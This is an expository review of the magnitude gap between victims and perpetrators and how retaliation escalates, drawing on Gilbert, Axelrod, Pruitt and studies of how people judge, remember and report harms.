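# The magnitude gap between victims and perpetrators, and how retaliation escalates

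## How an exchange of harms can grow when nobody means it to

The magnitude gap is the difference between how serious a harm seems to the person who suffered it and how serious it seems to the person who caused it. Victims tend to see the harm as more serious, and they often retaliate. A victim who only wants to get even will try to inflict an equal harm. But if the two sides judge the same harm differently, retaliation that seems equal to the victim will seem excessive to the original perpetrator, who then has a grievance too. In principle, two people can keep hurting each other more with every round while both believe they are only getting even. How often this happens in practice depends on more than the gap.

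Children's quarrels follow this pattern. In *He Who Cast the First Stone Probably Didn't*, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert (2006) recalls two brothers fighting in the back of the car on family trips. When a fight led to tears, their mother would turn round and hear their pleas. One boy would protest that his brother had hit him first, and the other would reply that his brother had hit him harder.

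Gilbert does not list the blows, but an exchange between the two boys, here called Tom and Ned, might go like this. Tom stretches his legs and his heel catches Ned's shin. Tom hardly notices, but Ned feels a kick and kicks back about as hard, as far as he can tell. Tom doesn't know why he was kicked, and it hurts, so he gives Ned a shove, which seems fair to him. Ned's shoulder hits the window. Tom meant only to shove him, but Ned feels both the shove and the window. He thinks his brother has thrown him against the side of the car, so he punches Tom on the arm, which seems about right to him. Tom starts to cry.

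Ned thinks he has answered a kick with a kick and a slam with a punch. Tom thinks his brother kicked him unprovoked, then punched him for a single shove. Neither boy is lying, and neither thinks he has done more than his brother did to him. Yet in four moves they have gone from a heel brushing a shin to a punch.

### The four steps of a turn

Victim and perpetrator are roles in a single incident. Tom is the perpetrator when his heel lands and the victim when Ned kicks back, and in a long quarrel both boys hold both roles many times. Retaliation is harm done in response to harm received. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, similarly defines revenge as a retaliatory response to a perceived harm or injustice. The word "perceived" matters because Ned is retaliating for a kick that, in Tom's version of events, never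 took place.

Each turn of the quarrel has four steps. One person harms the other. The victim judges how much it hurt and whether the other person meant it, chooses a response, and then carries it out. That act is the first step of the next turn, with the roles reversed.

The quarrel can grow at any of these steps, for different reasons. Ned's first kick comes from an error of judgment, since he mistakes a clumsy stretch for an attack. The slam against the window comes from an error of delivery, since Tom's shove did more than he intended. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, use "noise" for errors of delivery, where a partner gets a different outcome from the one the person intended. Their example is an e-mail that goes unanswered because a local network has broken down. A camera in the back of the car would have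 recorded Tom's error, because Ned's shoulder hit the glass, but would have shown Ned's error only as a puzzling kick.

After judging a harm, the victim chooses how to respond, and retaliation is only one option. In *Social Conflict*, the conflict researcher Dean Pruitt (2007) lists the others as yielding, doing nothing, and trying to solve the problem with the other side. Ned, for example, could have told Tom to move his feet. So even a very large gap in how two people judge a harm produces a spiral only if the victim retaliates and the other side does the same.

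Tit-for-tat is a rule for the choice step: do to the other side what it last did to you. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It was the simplest program entered in two computer tournaments, and it won both. The program cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Both boys in the car are following something like it. But the rule covers only the choice. A victim still has to judge how large the last harm was and make the response come out at the size intended. A program in Axelrod's tournaments could look up the other side's last move in the history of the game, while Tom and Ned have to work from a sore shin and a guess about what the other boy was trying to do.

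### How much, how deliberate, how justified

The judgment step involves three questions: how much harm the act did, how deliberate it was, and whether the person had a good enough reason to do it. People confuse these questions in conversation, and researchers often do too. A victim who says "that was a terrible thing to do" may be answering any of them.

Of Gilbert's two pleas, "He hit me harder" is a claim about the amount of harm, while "He hit me first" is a claim about justification. Someone who makes the second plea admits the blow but claims to have been entitled to it. Gilbert points out that law and custom almost everywhere accept this plea in some form, and treat a punch thrown second as legally and morally different from the same punch thrown first. But hitting back is acceptable only if the second blow is no harder than the first. Gilbert gives an example from the same summer,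 when the European Union condemned Israel for bombing Lebanon after the kidnapping of two Israeli soldiers. The EU accepted Israel's right to respond but objected to the force of the response. Another common plea, which is not in Gilbert's back-seat example, is "it was an accident". This is a claim about intent, and it can be true even of a blow that did a great deal of damage.

People can agree on any one of these and disagree on the rest. Tom might grant that his heel hurt Ned quite badly but insist that he never meant it, while Ned might admit that he punched Tom deliberately but insist that Tom had earned it. *Revenge Fantasies After Experiencing Traumatic Events*, a paper on sex differences in such fantasies, describes the wish to retaliate as growing out of all three judgments at once, when a person feels severely harmed, holds someone else responsible, and regards the harm as wrong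 and unjustified. This is a reasonable description of a person who wants revenge, but it is less useful for explaining why a quarrel grows, because the three judgments affect the exchange in different ways.

The amount of harm determines how large an equal response should be. If Ned overestimates the kick by half, his honest attempt to return it will be half as large again as it should be. Intent has more to do with whether people retaliate at all, since most do not hit someone for stumbling into them. Justification affects whether the exchange ends after the response. If Tom had accepted Ned's kick as fair repayment for the heel, he would have had no reason to retaliate. But he thought he had done nothing, so he saw the kick as a new offence. Two brothers who measured every blow perfectly but disagreed about who owed whom could keep trading blows all the way to New York, but the blows would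 get larger only if they also disagreed about how much each one hurt.

### Misjudged and chosen escalation

Escalation is growth in the size of successive harms. Pruitt defines it as a party's turn to heavier tactics than before, such as demands instead of requests, or threats instead of angry statements. One side can escalate alone, as when the chair of a wandering meeting first suggests returning to the topic, then insists on it, and finally pounds on the table. A retaliation spiral needs two sides, each responding to the other's act with a larger one.

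Tom and Ned escalate by misjudgment, but people also escalate deliberately. Pruitt's main illustration of a spiral is a dispute at a Kentucky coal mine between 1978 and 1980. The miners held 27 wildcat strikes. Management fired some of them and took the union to court for breach of contract, and 115 miners spent a night in jail. The strikes continued, and a wave of bomb threats, sabotage and theft followed. Miners began bringing guns to work in their cars. All of this could have happened without anyone misjudging how severe any action was. A manager who goes to court after firing miners has failed to stop a strike presumably knows that a lawsuit is a heavier step, and takes it for that reason.

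The motives for such steps vary. An angry person may want the other side to suffer more than it inflicted. Other people hit harder to win or to deter another attack. Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues (2025) find the same variety among states in *Understanding Escalation*, a RAND Corporation framework prepared for the US Army. Germany introduced gas in the First World War to win battles. The United States stepped up its bombing of North Vietnam partly to weaken the enemy's ability to wage war, but mainly to warn of the harm that continued fighting would bring. A state that is attacked may then escalate too, either to make up for its losses or to show that it will not let its opponent dictate terms. Both sides in such an exchange can judge the size of each blow accurately.

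In the same framework, the category that Mazarr and colleagues call inadvertent escalation is closer to the back-seat example. One party takes a step that it does not regard as escalation, but the opponent sees an important line crossed. The opponent will more likely than not presume that the crossing was deliberate, especially in a war or an intense crisis. This only partly overlaps with the magnitude gap. A government may know exactly how much damage its attack did without knowing that the other side considered the target off limits. It has then misjudged what the enemy cares about, which can happen even when the two sides agree on how much harm the attack caused.

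One way to tell mistaken from deliberate escalation is to imagine showing both parties an accurate measurement of every blow. Someone who escalated by mistake would be surprised and might apologise, while someone who did so on purpose would learn nothing new. The magnitude gap can explain only the extra harm that the striker was unaware of.

Real quarrels usually mix unintended and deliberate escalation, and the two are hard to separate. Suppose Ned wrongly concludes that Tom kicked him on purpose, gets angry, and decides to kick back twice as hard to teach him a lesson. Correcting his mistake about Tom's intent might have prevented the kick, but Ned still doubled the force deliberately. The mixture can also change as a conflict goes on, and people who began by trying to match the harm done to them may end up trying to win. Pruitt describes how hostile attitudes set in, trust breaks down,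 and each party comes to want to punish or defeat the other rather than just get its way.

People in a quarrel nearly always see the other side's escalation as deliberate. Pruitt calls this one-sided vision, in which each party sees the other as a perpetual aggressor and itself as merely defending. Asked whether the United States and Russia were in an arms race, Ronald Reagan said no, because "they are racing and we are simply trying to keep up". A party that sees the conflict this way has no reason to doubt its own measure of the harm.

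### Exchanges that last without growing

An exchange of harms can also go on for years without getting worse. Axelrod saw this as the main trouble with tit-for-tat. Once a feud starts, two sides that both follow the rule have no way to end it, because each retaliation provokes the next. Axelrod mentions feuds between families in Albania and the Middle East that have lasted for decades, long after the original injury has faded from memory.

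Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, notes that one mistaken defection (the uncooperative move in the game) can echo indefinitely between two players who both use tit-for-tat. Suppose both have been cooperating and the first player defects by accident. On the next move, the second player copies the defection, while the first copies the second player's earlier cooperation. They continue to take turns defecting until the game ends or another accident intervenes. The defections never get bigger, because the only moves are cooperate and defect, so a model of this kind cannot produce a spiral of growing harms.

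When blows can differ in size, an exchange stays level if each reply matches the blow before it and grows if each reply is larger. Axelrod proposes returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat. If both sides did that, each reply would be a tenth smaller than the blow before it, and the seventh reply would be less than half the size of the first blow.

Most escalations, in Pruitt's view, subside fairly quickly. For example, teachers strike and then negotiate, or a couple shout about money and then apologise. Others settle into what Pruitt calls a semi-permanent state, such as the conflict in Northern Ireland from 1968 to 1998. These conflicts can persist even when neither side misjudges how much harm the last blow did. Groups make hostility a norm and enforce it on their own members. Leaders and activists acquire a stake in the fight, and neighbours who might have mediated take sides. The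 length of a conflict is therefore poor evidence that its parties are misjudging each other's harms.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence on the magnitude gap concerns the judgment step. It comes from people's accounts of harms they suffered or caused, and from experiments that assign people the role of victim or perpetrator and ask them about the same incident. Research on hostile attribution bias, the tendency to read an ambiguous harm as deliberate, also concerns this step, but it covers judgments of intent, not of how much harm was done. Studies of how avengers and their targets see an act of revenge cover the next round of judgment, after the retaliation has reversed the roles.

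In force-matching experiments, people who try to return a push with equal force push harder than they were pushed. These experiments bear on delivery, and since they involve no insult or grievance, anger doesn't explain the error. Laboratory contests in which the winner of a round sets a blast of noise for the loser bear mainly on choice. A player who picks a loud blast may be angry, may want to put the opponent off, or may have found the last blast louder than it was, and the volume setting alone is not enough to tell which. With language models, tests that present a quarrel from one party's side bear on judgment, and simulations that let AI agents strike back bear on choice. Histories of feuds and group conflicts follow exchanges over many turns, so they can show whether harms grew, but they seldom show which step caused the growth.

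## How victims and perpetrators judge the same harm

Researchers who compare how victims and perpetrators judge a harm have to make sure that both are judging the same one. When people describe harms from their own lives, victims and perpetrators usually describe different incidents. When everyone reads the same story, the harm is identical, but nobody has suffered it. A few researchers have questioned both parties to one real incident, and at least one team has arranged a real but minor harm in a laboratory. Some kind of gap appears in most of these designs, but whether people disagree about how bad the harm was, or only about how deliberate or excusable it was, depends a good deal on the design.

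### Remembered incidents

For *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Interpersonal Conflict* (1990), Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman asked 63 people to write about a time when someone made them angry and a time when they made someone else angry. They then noted which features each story contained. Perpetrators usually presented what they had done as meaningful and understandable, while victims tended to present it as arbitrary or incomprehensible. Victims also placed the incident in a longer history, with continuing harm, loss and grievance, while perpetrators tended to describe an isolated event that was over and had no lasting consequences.

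In an invented example, a missed birthday dinner could produce both a perpetrator's and a victim's account. The woman who missed it writes that a deadline kept her at the office and that she and her friend were laughing about it by the weekend. Her friend writes that she waited in the restaurant for an hour, never got a proper explanation, and has not counted on her since.

Each person wrote as both victim and perpetrator, so the difference can't come from touchy people writing as victims and thick-skinned people writing as perpetrators. But the two roles involved different incidents. People recalling a time they were wronged may pick one that still upsets them, while people recalling a time they wronged someone else may pick one they are comfortable telling a psychologist about. They can also describe only the wrongs they noticed committing. Tom hardly felt his heel touch Ned's shin, so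 he would never have written about it. The victims' stories may therefore describe worse harms, not just similar harms judged more harshly.

In the stories, victims and perpetrators also seemed to disagree about where an incident begins. Several findings fit a pattern in which the victim says nothing through a series of provocations and finally responds to all of them. The perpetrator, who knows only about the last one, sees the response as an overreaction. The two could agree on how bad each provocation was and still disagree widely about what response would be fair.

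Kearns and Fincham (2005) used the same method to study romantic relationships, asking people to recall one transgression they had suffered and one they had committed. According to Gosse's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Role Differences in the Perception of Injustice*, victims in this study were more likely to find the other person's behaviour incomprehensible and their own anger justified. Perpetrators were more likely to see their behaviour as impulsive, justified and caused by circumstances, and to think it had done their partner little harm. These differences were smaller in satisfying relationships.

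Researchers need ratings to measure how large the difference is, because stories only show what people chose to mention. In one of her own studies, Gosse asked 160 people to recall an unfair act in a close or casual relationship and rate it on seven-point scales. Some recalled an act they had committed, and others recalled one they had suffered. Victims rated their incidents as more severe and more unfair than perpetrators did. Role accounted for about 4% of the variation in severity ratings and about 5% in unfairness ratings.

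Psychologists often express such a difference as *d*, the distance between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread. Gosse's severity result converts to a *d* of roughly 0.4. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen victim would give a higher severity rating than a randomly chosen perpetrator about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no gap. The difference is therefore modest, and many perpetrators rated their own offences as more severe than many victims rated the offences against them.

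The severity gap was also wider in poor relationships. Victims who thought well of the relationship gave lower severity ratings, while perpetrators' ratings hardly changed with its quality. Gosse points out that the lower ratings could mean either that people judge a harm more leniently when it comes from someone they are close to, or that people in good relationships had milder harms to recall.

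One study of children gives some reason to think that differences between the incidents victims and perpetrators describe don't fully explain the gap. In *Being Hurt and Hurting Others*, Wainryb, Brehl and Matwin (2005) collected accounts from 112 children and adolescents of times they had been hurt and times they had hurt someone else. The children described similar kinds of harm in both roles but judged them differently in moral terms. The harms may still have differed in severity, since two shoves are the same kind of harm even if only one knocks a child over.

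### One story read in two roles

In three studies reported in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, Stillwell and Baumeister (1997) had people read a story while identifying with either its victim or its perpetrator, then retell it in their own words. Because everyone read the same story, differences between the retellings could not come from differences between the incidents. The researchers could also compare each retelling with the original, which is impossible with memories of a real quarrel.

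People in both roles distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than a control group. Perpetrators left out facts that made the offence look severe or made them look responsible, and they embellished the mitigating circumstances and their own kind actions. Victims dwelt on the severity of the offence and played down anything good that the perpetrator had done. Both distorted the story mainly by leaving things out, rather than by making things up. The pattern held in a study where people retold the story again three to five days later, and in another where some of them were told to be as accurate as possible.

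These studies suggest that the victim's account and the perpetrator's are both inaccurate, at least when the people giving them have only read about the harm. The two retellings departed from the facts by similar amounts, in opposite directions. However, a retelling doesn't show how bad a person thinks the harm was. A reader could leave out the perpetrator's apology and still, if asked, give the harm the same rating as everyone else.

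Victims and perpetrators of the same act seem to disagree more about whether it was justified than about how aggressive it was. *Actor or victim of aggression* compared, in four experiments, how people judged an aggressive act as the person who did it and as the person who received it. Actors consistently rated the act as more appropriate than recipients did, but the two roles did not differ significantly in how aggressive they rated it.

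Victims and perpetrators differ similarly over everyday rudeness, though the pattern is less clear-cut. In *I and My Friends are Good People*, Hess, Cossette and Hareli (2016) had 212 people read about a driver who cuts off another car at a motorway exit, or about a bus passenger who talks louder and louder into a phone. Half the versions cast the reader as the perpetrator ("I cut another driver off") and half as the victim. On an 11-point scale from rude to civil, imagined perpetrators rated the behaviour 4.52 on average and imagined victims 3.74 (*d* = 0.39). They differed more about the cause, which imagined perpetrators considered much more temporary than imagined victims did (*d* = 0.59).

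When the offender was a friend, the gap in rudeness ratings disappeared, within the margin of error. Another 245 people read about a friend who takes a long phone call in the middle of a personal conversation, or who backs out of dinner at the last minute for a better invitation, and imagined themselves as the perpetrator or the victim. Perpetrators still saw the cause as more temporary and more situational than victims did (*d* = 0.40 for each), and as less under the perpetrator's control. The friends' offences differed from the strangers', so friendship may not be the only reason the gap disappeared.

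If two drivers are equally careless and only one of them hits someone, observers usually judge the unlucky driver more harshly. Frisch, Kneer and colleagues ran three experiments on cases like this, with plans registered in advance. They randomly assigned 950 people to imagine being the perpetrator, the victim or a bystander. The outcome affected moral judgments by a very similar amount in all three roles, although victims might be expected to give it more weight than perpetrators.

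### Two people and one real incident

Mikula, Athenstaedt and colleagues (1998) asked both members of romantic couples and of pairs of same-sex friends about the same real incidents. Each person was the victim in one incident and the perpetrator in another, which separates the effect of the role from the effect of being a forgiving or resentful person. According to Gosse's account, victims generally rated the incident as more unjust than perpetrators did, and saw the perpetrator's behaviour as more intentional and more blameworthy.

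In the first two of the four studies, the usual gap appeared whether the victim or the perpetrator had reported the event. But in the other two, the gap reversed when the perpetrator had reported it. In those cases, victims thought the event less unjust and more deserved than perpetrators did, and perpetrators blamed themselves more than their victims blamed them.

Mikula and colleagues suggested that the quality of the relationship had more influence on events that perpetrators recalled. Gosse objects that this would require a particular statistical interaction, which Mikula's team looked for and did not find. Her simpler explanation is that a perpetrator who volunteers an offence has probably come to terms with his guilt, and that the victim may give him credit for confessing.

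Whichever explanation is right, the direction of the gap depends partly on who picks the incident. The incidents victims pick are more relevant to the study of retaliation. A person has to notice a harm and resent it before hitting back, so quarrels are more likely to start from the sort of event a victim would report than from an offence that bothers only the person who committed it.

For *Victim and Perpetrator Accounts of Hurtful Messages* (2014), romantic partners each described something hurtful that the other had said. The messages that trained judges rated as more hurtful had generally hurt the victims more, so victims were responding to real differences between remarks. They could still have overestimated how hurtful all the remarks were, because overestimating each one by a similar amount would leave their order unchanged.

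The cleanest design would have a researcher watch one person actually harm another. Adams and Inesi (2016) came close in the fourth study of *Impediments to Forgiveness*. They put people in pairs and gave one of them the chance to do something pleasant at the other's expense, leaving the partner with a tedious survey. The harm was small but real, and both people knew exactly what it was. Victims still saw it as more intentional than the perpetrators said it was. The sample was small, but Adams and Inesi found the same disagreement about intent in their studies of remembered and imagined offences. Across the studies as a whole, victims also underestimated how much the people who had wronged them wanted forgiveness.

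Since the measure was intent, this experiment leaves open whether the two people would also have disagreed about how unpleasant the survey was.

### Recalled and imagined harm compared

McCarthy, Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Is the victim-perpetrator asymmetry stronger in situations where blame is being assigned?*, used two of the main designs side by side, with 1,371 people in all. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan and committed to publishing the study before anyone knew the results. The researchers are therefore unlikely to have reported only the comparisons with favorable results.

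In McCarthy and colleagues' first study, participants read a short description of an aggressive encounter from the victim's or the perpetrator's point of view. In the second, participants recalled either a time when they had intentionally harmed someone or a time when someone had harmed them. In each study, half the participants were told that the researchers wanted to determine who was more to blame, and the other half were told nothing about blame. The researchers expected the gap to be wider among those told about blame. They reasoned that people who expect a verdict have more motivation to argue their case.

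Telling people about blame made no difference to the gap in either study. People might still slant their judgments in a real argument, where the other party is present and an apology or a punishment may depend on the outcome. An anonymous participant has little to lose by admitting that she did something hurtful.

In both studies, victims saw more intent to harm than perpetrators did, but they judged the harm to be greater only when people recalled real incidents. In the study with the written encounter, where both groups had the same facts, they gave similar ratings of how much harm the act had done.

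The gap in intent is more striking in the second study because victims gave higher ratings of intent even though the instructions should have raised the perpetrators' ratings. Perpetrators had to think of a time when they harmed someone on purpose, while victims only had to think of a time when someone harmed them.

The registered report may have found no gap in harm because victims and perpetrators differ little about the size of a harm, in which case the recalled incidents produced a gap because victims recalled worse ones. Or a real gap may arise only when the victim has felt the injury rather than read about it. The report's results fit both explanations. Other vignette studies have not settled the question either, and an earlier one by McCarthy and Rivers did find a gap in judged severity. But with a sample this large, the registered report would very likely have detected a gap as large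 as the one in Gosse's study, so reading a story in different roles does not reliably create a difference in judged harm, if it creates one at all.

### Perpetrators who see more harm than their victims

In some studies, perpetrators rate the harm as greater than victims do. Feeney and Hill (2006) had both partners in 107 couples report on the same hurtful events. Perpetrators saw less malice in their own behaviour than their victims did, as usual. But they believed they had done more damage to their partners' well-being than their partners reported.

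Hess and colleagues found the same reversal among people who only imagined the offence. People who imagined cutting off another driver or shouting into a phone expected the victim to feel worse than imagined victims said they would feel (*d* = 0.55). The difference was nearly as large when the offender was a friend (*d* = 0.43). Participants seem to have wanted to look good in either role. As perpetrators, they said they would probably apologise, and as victims, they said they would get over it. Imagined victims rated a stranger's behaviour as ruder than imagined perpetrators did, but expected to be less upset by it than the perpetrators predicted.

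This is a reason to be cautious about relying on what people say they would feel. A reader who thinks he would shrug off a rude driver might react differently when one actually swerves in front of him. Feeney and Hill's findings are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the couples were reporting on things that had happened between them. A partner who sees the other in tears and feels guilty may well overestimate how long the hurt lasts.

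Gosse also found that couples judged each other generously. She seated the partners in dating and married couples in separate rooms and asked both about one unfair act from their relationship. The partners then swapped roles for a second act. Among the 58 couples with usable answers, perpetrators blamed themselves more than their victims blamed them (averages of 5.71 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale). Victims also accepted more blame than perpetrators gave them (2.74 against 2.30), though this difference appeared in only one of the two orders in which couples took their roles.

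Her procedure favoured agreement, however. Before handing out the questionnaires, she checked that both partners remembered the event, thought it unfair, and agreed about who had wronged whom. If a perpetrator thought he had done nothing wrong, she used a different event. The couples were also happy, with an average rating of about 6 out of 7 for relationship quality and none in the lower half of the scale. The study is good evidence that contented couples can be gracious about offences they already agree on, but it excluded disputes like Tom and Ned's, in which the two sides disagree about whether there was a first kick.

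In a much larger 2026 study, Fanny Lalot and her colleagues collected accounts from 1,131 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, Switzerland, France and Germany who had betrayed someone's trust. Simply Psychology's *Betrayers usually accept personal responsibility for their actions* reports that most blamed themselves rather than the victim or the relationship. The exception was betrayal at work, where people blamed the victim almost as much as themselves. Up to a third of the betrayals were more than ten years old, and many of the accounts described lingering guilt, whereas Baumeister and colleagues found that perpetrators described closed, isolated incidents.

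People who accept responsibility can still underestimate the damage, however, and without the victims' side the study can't show how the two accounts would have compared. The choice of incident also matters. Betrayers mentioned manipulation and psychological abuse much less often than victims had in earlier research, perhaps because people who do such things don't remember them as betrayals, or would rather not write about them. The study does rule out the idea that perpetrators generally deny what they did.

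### Which of the three judgments differs most reliably

Of the three judgments, intent shows the most reliable gap. Victims saw more intent than perpetrators did in recalled incidents, in written ones, in events shared by couples and friends, and after a real harm in the laboratory. Feeney and Hill's perpetrators saw less malice in their own acts than their victims did, even though they overestimated the damage. Justification shows the next most reliable gap. Perpetrators give reasons in their stories where victims give none, and people judging identical aggressive acts find them more appropriate when they take the actor's role than when they take the recipient's. But the generous couples show that this disagreement can shrink or reverse when two people are on good terms and agree that something unfair happened.

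The gap in how much harm victims and perpetrators see, which gives the magnitude gap its name, is the least dependable of the differences between their judgments. It appears fairly consistently in studies where people recall different incidents, but those studies are the least able to show that victims and perpetrators judge the same harm differently. When people in both roles read the same account, the gap sometimes disappears, and in some couples it reverses.

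The evidence for a bias is weakest for judgments of how much harm was done, which set the size of an equal response, and stronger for judgments of intent and justification. So the magnitude gap can better explain why quarrels start and continue than why retaliation becomes more severe, except when victims who think an injury was deliberate choose to hit back harder.

Ratings also can't show by how much a victim who misjudges the harm would over-retaliate. The points on a rating scale have no fixed size, so a 6 from the victim and a 5 from the perpetrator don't mean that the victim judged the harm to be a fifth larger. Working out whether an exchange will escalate requires the ratio of harm returned to harm received, and to get that ratio, people have to do something measurable to each other.

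Nearly all of this research also comes from Western countries. Peters (2023) reviewed 21 articles for a master's thesis, *The Victim & Offender Magnitude Gap*, and noted the lack of studies from other cultures. Lalot's five-country sample, one of the broadest so far, included only countries in Western Europe and North America.

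## Why the two accounts differ

Victims and perpetrators could give different accounts for several reasons, each with different consequences for retaliation. When researchers ask people to choose an incident, victims may simply choose worse ones. If that is the only reason, two people quarrelling over the same blow may well agree about how bad it was. Differences in memory would matter most in a long quarrel, where both sides keep a tally of old wrongs. Differences in what people notice, or want to believe, could distort retaliation from the very next blow. And two people who privately agree about the harm may still describe it differently to a friend or a court, which affects who takes whose side.

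### The choice of incident

If the gap exists only because victims choose worse incidents to describe, it should disappear when everyone judges the same incident. In McCarthy and colleagues' registered report, the gap disappeared for the amount of harm but not for intent.

People may choose which acts to report by intent as well as by severity. In *EEG evidence that morally relevant autobiographical memories can be suppressed*, participants rated their own morally wrong acts as less intentional, less vivid and longer ago than their morally right ones. They may have been excusing themselves, but they may also have preferred to report partly accidental wrongs from years earlier. Good deeds are also nearly always deliberate, so wrong acts would be rated as less intentional on average even if everyone were honest. Choosing less intentional acts can't explain the whole gap in intent, however,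 because the perpetrators in McCarthy's study had to recall deliberate harms.

### Remembering more wrongs suffered than done

*Asymmetric memory for harming versus being harmed* (Helion, Helzer and colleagues, 2019) compared how many wrongs people could recall in each role. People recalled more occasions when they had been the victim. Four further studies looked for the reason. In one, the difference arose because people saw their experiences as victims more negatively than their experiences as perpetrators. Another found that victims' memories emphasized the perpetrator's intent more than perpetrators' memories did. When people recalled unintentional wrongs, the difference in number disappeared.

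These results suggest that people remember being wronged because it felt bad, and that it felt bad partly because they thought the other person meant it.

The result for unintentional wrongs also fits the explanation that perpetrators forget in order to protect themselves, since people have little reason to forget what they did by accident. If this is right, perpetrators' memories should depend on how threatening the wrong was. Helion and colleagues tested this in their last study and found that threat affected only victims' memories.

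A similar imbalance appears when people describe memories without being asked about wrongdoing. *Morality across time* (Messina, Cardenas-Egúsquiza and Berntsen, 2026) analysed memories from 494 people who had each described four events, the latest from the past week and the earliest from more than a year before. Coders found moral content in 420 of the memories. The writer had suffered a wrong in about 37 of these (8.9%) and had committed one in about 11 (2.6%).

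The pattern reversed for good deeds. The writer had done the good deed in 60.5% of the moral memories and received it in 18.9%. Bad feeling can't explain this reversal. Better memory for one's own actions could, but then people should remember their own wrongs well too. A wish to think well of oneself would explain both results, and so would a reluctance to describe one's misdeeds to a researcher.

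Neither team had a record of how many wrongs people had actually done or suffered. Each harm one person does to another counts once for the victim and once for the perpetrator, so the two totals must match in a closed group. They may not match in a study's sample, because one bullying manager can wrong thirty employees and may never join the study.

Feelings about a wrong also change over time, in a way that should bring the two sides closer. *Guilt Endures While Anger Fades* (Buzzo, Cardenas Egusquiza and Berntsen, 2026) reports two studies with at least 289 people each. People felt worse about their own wrongs when they recalled them than they had at the time, while their bad feelings about wrongs they had suffered had faded. The two sides may therefore be furthest apart in the first few moments, which is when Tom and Ned were hitting each other.

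The feeling attached to a memory can fade while the details remain. Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings*, tested whether forgiving a wrong changes what victims remember or only how it feels. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories*, forgiven wrongs felt more neutral and less intense, but people remembered them just as clearly. The same was true of perpetrators who had been forgiven. People may also find it easier to forgive a wrong that has already stopped hurting. Either way, two people can disagree about how bad an incident was without either having forgotten anything.

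### More victims than perpetrators

In surveys of sexual aggression, far more people report being victims than report being perpetrators. *Prevalence of Sexual Aggression Victimization and Perpetration* (Krahé, Schuster and Tomaszewska, 2021) surveyed 1,172 students at four universities in Berlin and Brandenburg about their experiences since age 14. The survey had 36 specific questions about sexual acts others had imposed on the student and 36 matching questions about acts the student had imposed on others. Among students with only opposite-sex partners, 60.8% of women reported being victims, but only 16.7% of men reported being perpetrators. For male victims and female perpetrators, the figures were 32.7% and 9.4%. In both directions, the reported rate of victimization was more than three times the reported rate of perpetration.

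Krahé and colleagues compared the two ratios to test two common explanations for the gap. If men miss women's refusals because they mistake friendliness for sexual interest, the gap should be wider when men are the perpetrators. If people hide their own aggression because others disapprove of it, the gap should be wider when women are the perpetrators, since people disapprove more of aggression in women. The gap was about the same in both cases. Krahé and colleagues allow that both explanations could still be true, with men misreading the situation and women concealing what they did.

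The paper also considers two explanations that apply equally to both sexes. One is that some perpetrators may have several victims or may not be among the students surveyed. The other is that victims know firsthand that they did not consent, while perpetrators have to infer it.

The survey's detailed figures for the whole sample bear on both ideas. The gap was wider between strangers, where one offender can easily have many victims, than between current or former partners. In the survey, 41.5% of women reported aggression by a stranger, and 7.5% of men reported aggression against a stranger. For partners, the ratio was about 3 to 1.

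The gap between women's and men's reports was no narrower for force than for verbal pressure. Among women, 17.4% reported that a partner or former partner had used or threatened force, while 3.6% of men admitted doing so. For verbal pressure, the figures were 18.4% and 4.6%. This does not support the idea that perpetrators merely missed signs of unwillingness. If they had, the gap should be narrower for force, because it is hard to force someone without noticing that she is unwilling. The comparison is rough, however, because only 15 men admitted force against a partner.

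Questioning both partners in a couple removes the problem of offenders outside the sample. In a study by Kuijpers that Krahé and colleagues cite, partners disagreed about 88% of the cases of sexual victimization that one of them reported. Forgetting, concealment or different ideas of what counts as coercion could explain that much disagreement, but a few offenders with many victims can't.

Perpetrators know about some harms that their victims never discover, which should reduce how many harms victims report. In the betrayal study that Simply Psychology describes, 65% of victims eventually found out, so about a third could not have reported the betrayal.

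### What each side notices and wants to believe

In all three experiments in *(Not) Thinking about you* (Siem and Barth, 2019), victims focused on themselves more than perpetrators did. Siem and Barth assigned the two roles to 740 participants in total. Two experiments used imagined conflicts between individuals, and the third used a conflict between groups that participants believed was real.

Wainryb and colleagues found something similar in children's stories. The children's accounts of being hurt were fairly coherent and centred on their own experience. When the same children described hurting someone, they kept switching between their own experience and the other child's. The two kinds of story were equally long and detailed, so perpetrators weren't just saying less. *Harming Others and Being Harmed*, a thesis on 198 undergraduates, likewise found that accounts of harmful events emphasised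 what victims felt and what transgressors did.

These findings suggest that self-focus is not why perpetrators underestimate a harm. A perpetrator who is thinking about the victim might overestimate the damage, as the perpetrators in Feeney and Hill's study did. Victims' self-focus could still widen the gap by making their own pain seem worse. But Siem and Barth related self-focus to people's willingness to reconcile, so their results don't show whether it changes how bad a harm seems.

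Perpetrators may also misjudge a harm because they want to think well of themselves. The best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew exactly what people had done. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, participants decided how to split money five times, each time with a different anonymous partner. They later recalled how much they had given on average, and earned money for accuracy. According to PsyPost's *Selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous*, Ryan Carlson of Yale and his collaborators ran five such experiments with 3,190 people.

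Participants tended to remember giving more than they had, and the error occurred mainly among those who had given less than they thought fair. The error disappeared when being unfair no longer threatened their self-image. A general tendency to remember round or middling numbers would not depend on self-image.

This seems to conflict with Helion's last study, which found no self-protection among perpetrators. But Helion and colleagues were studying whether people remember a wrong at all, while Carlson's team measured how selfish people remembered being. Someone can remember that he short-changed a partner and still be wrong about the amount. McCarthy's finding that talk of blame did not widen the gap is harder to reconcile with Carlson's, unless people protect their self-image just as much when nobody has mentioned blame.

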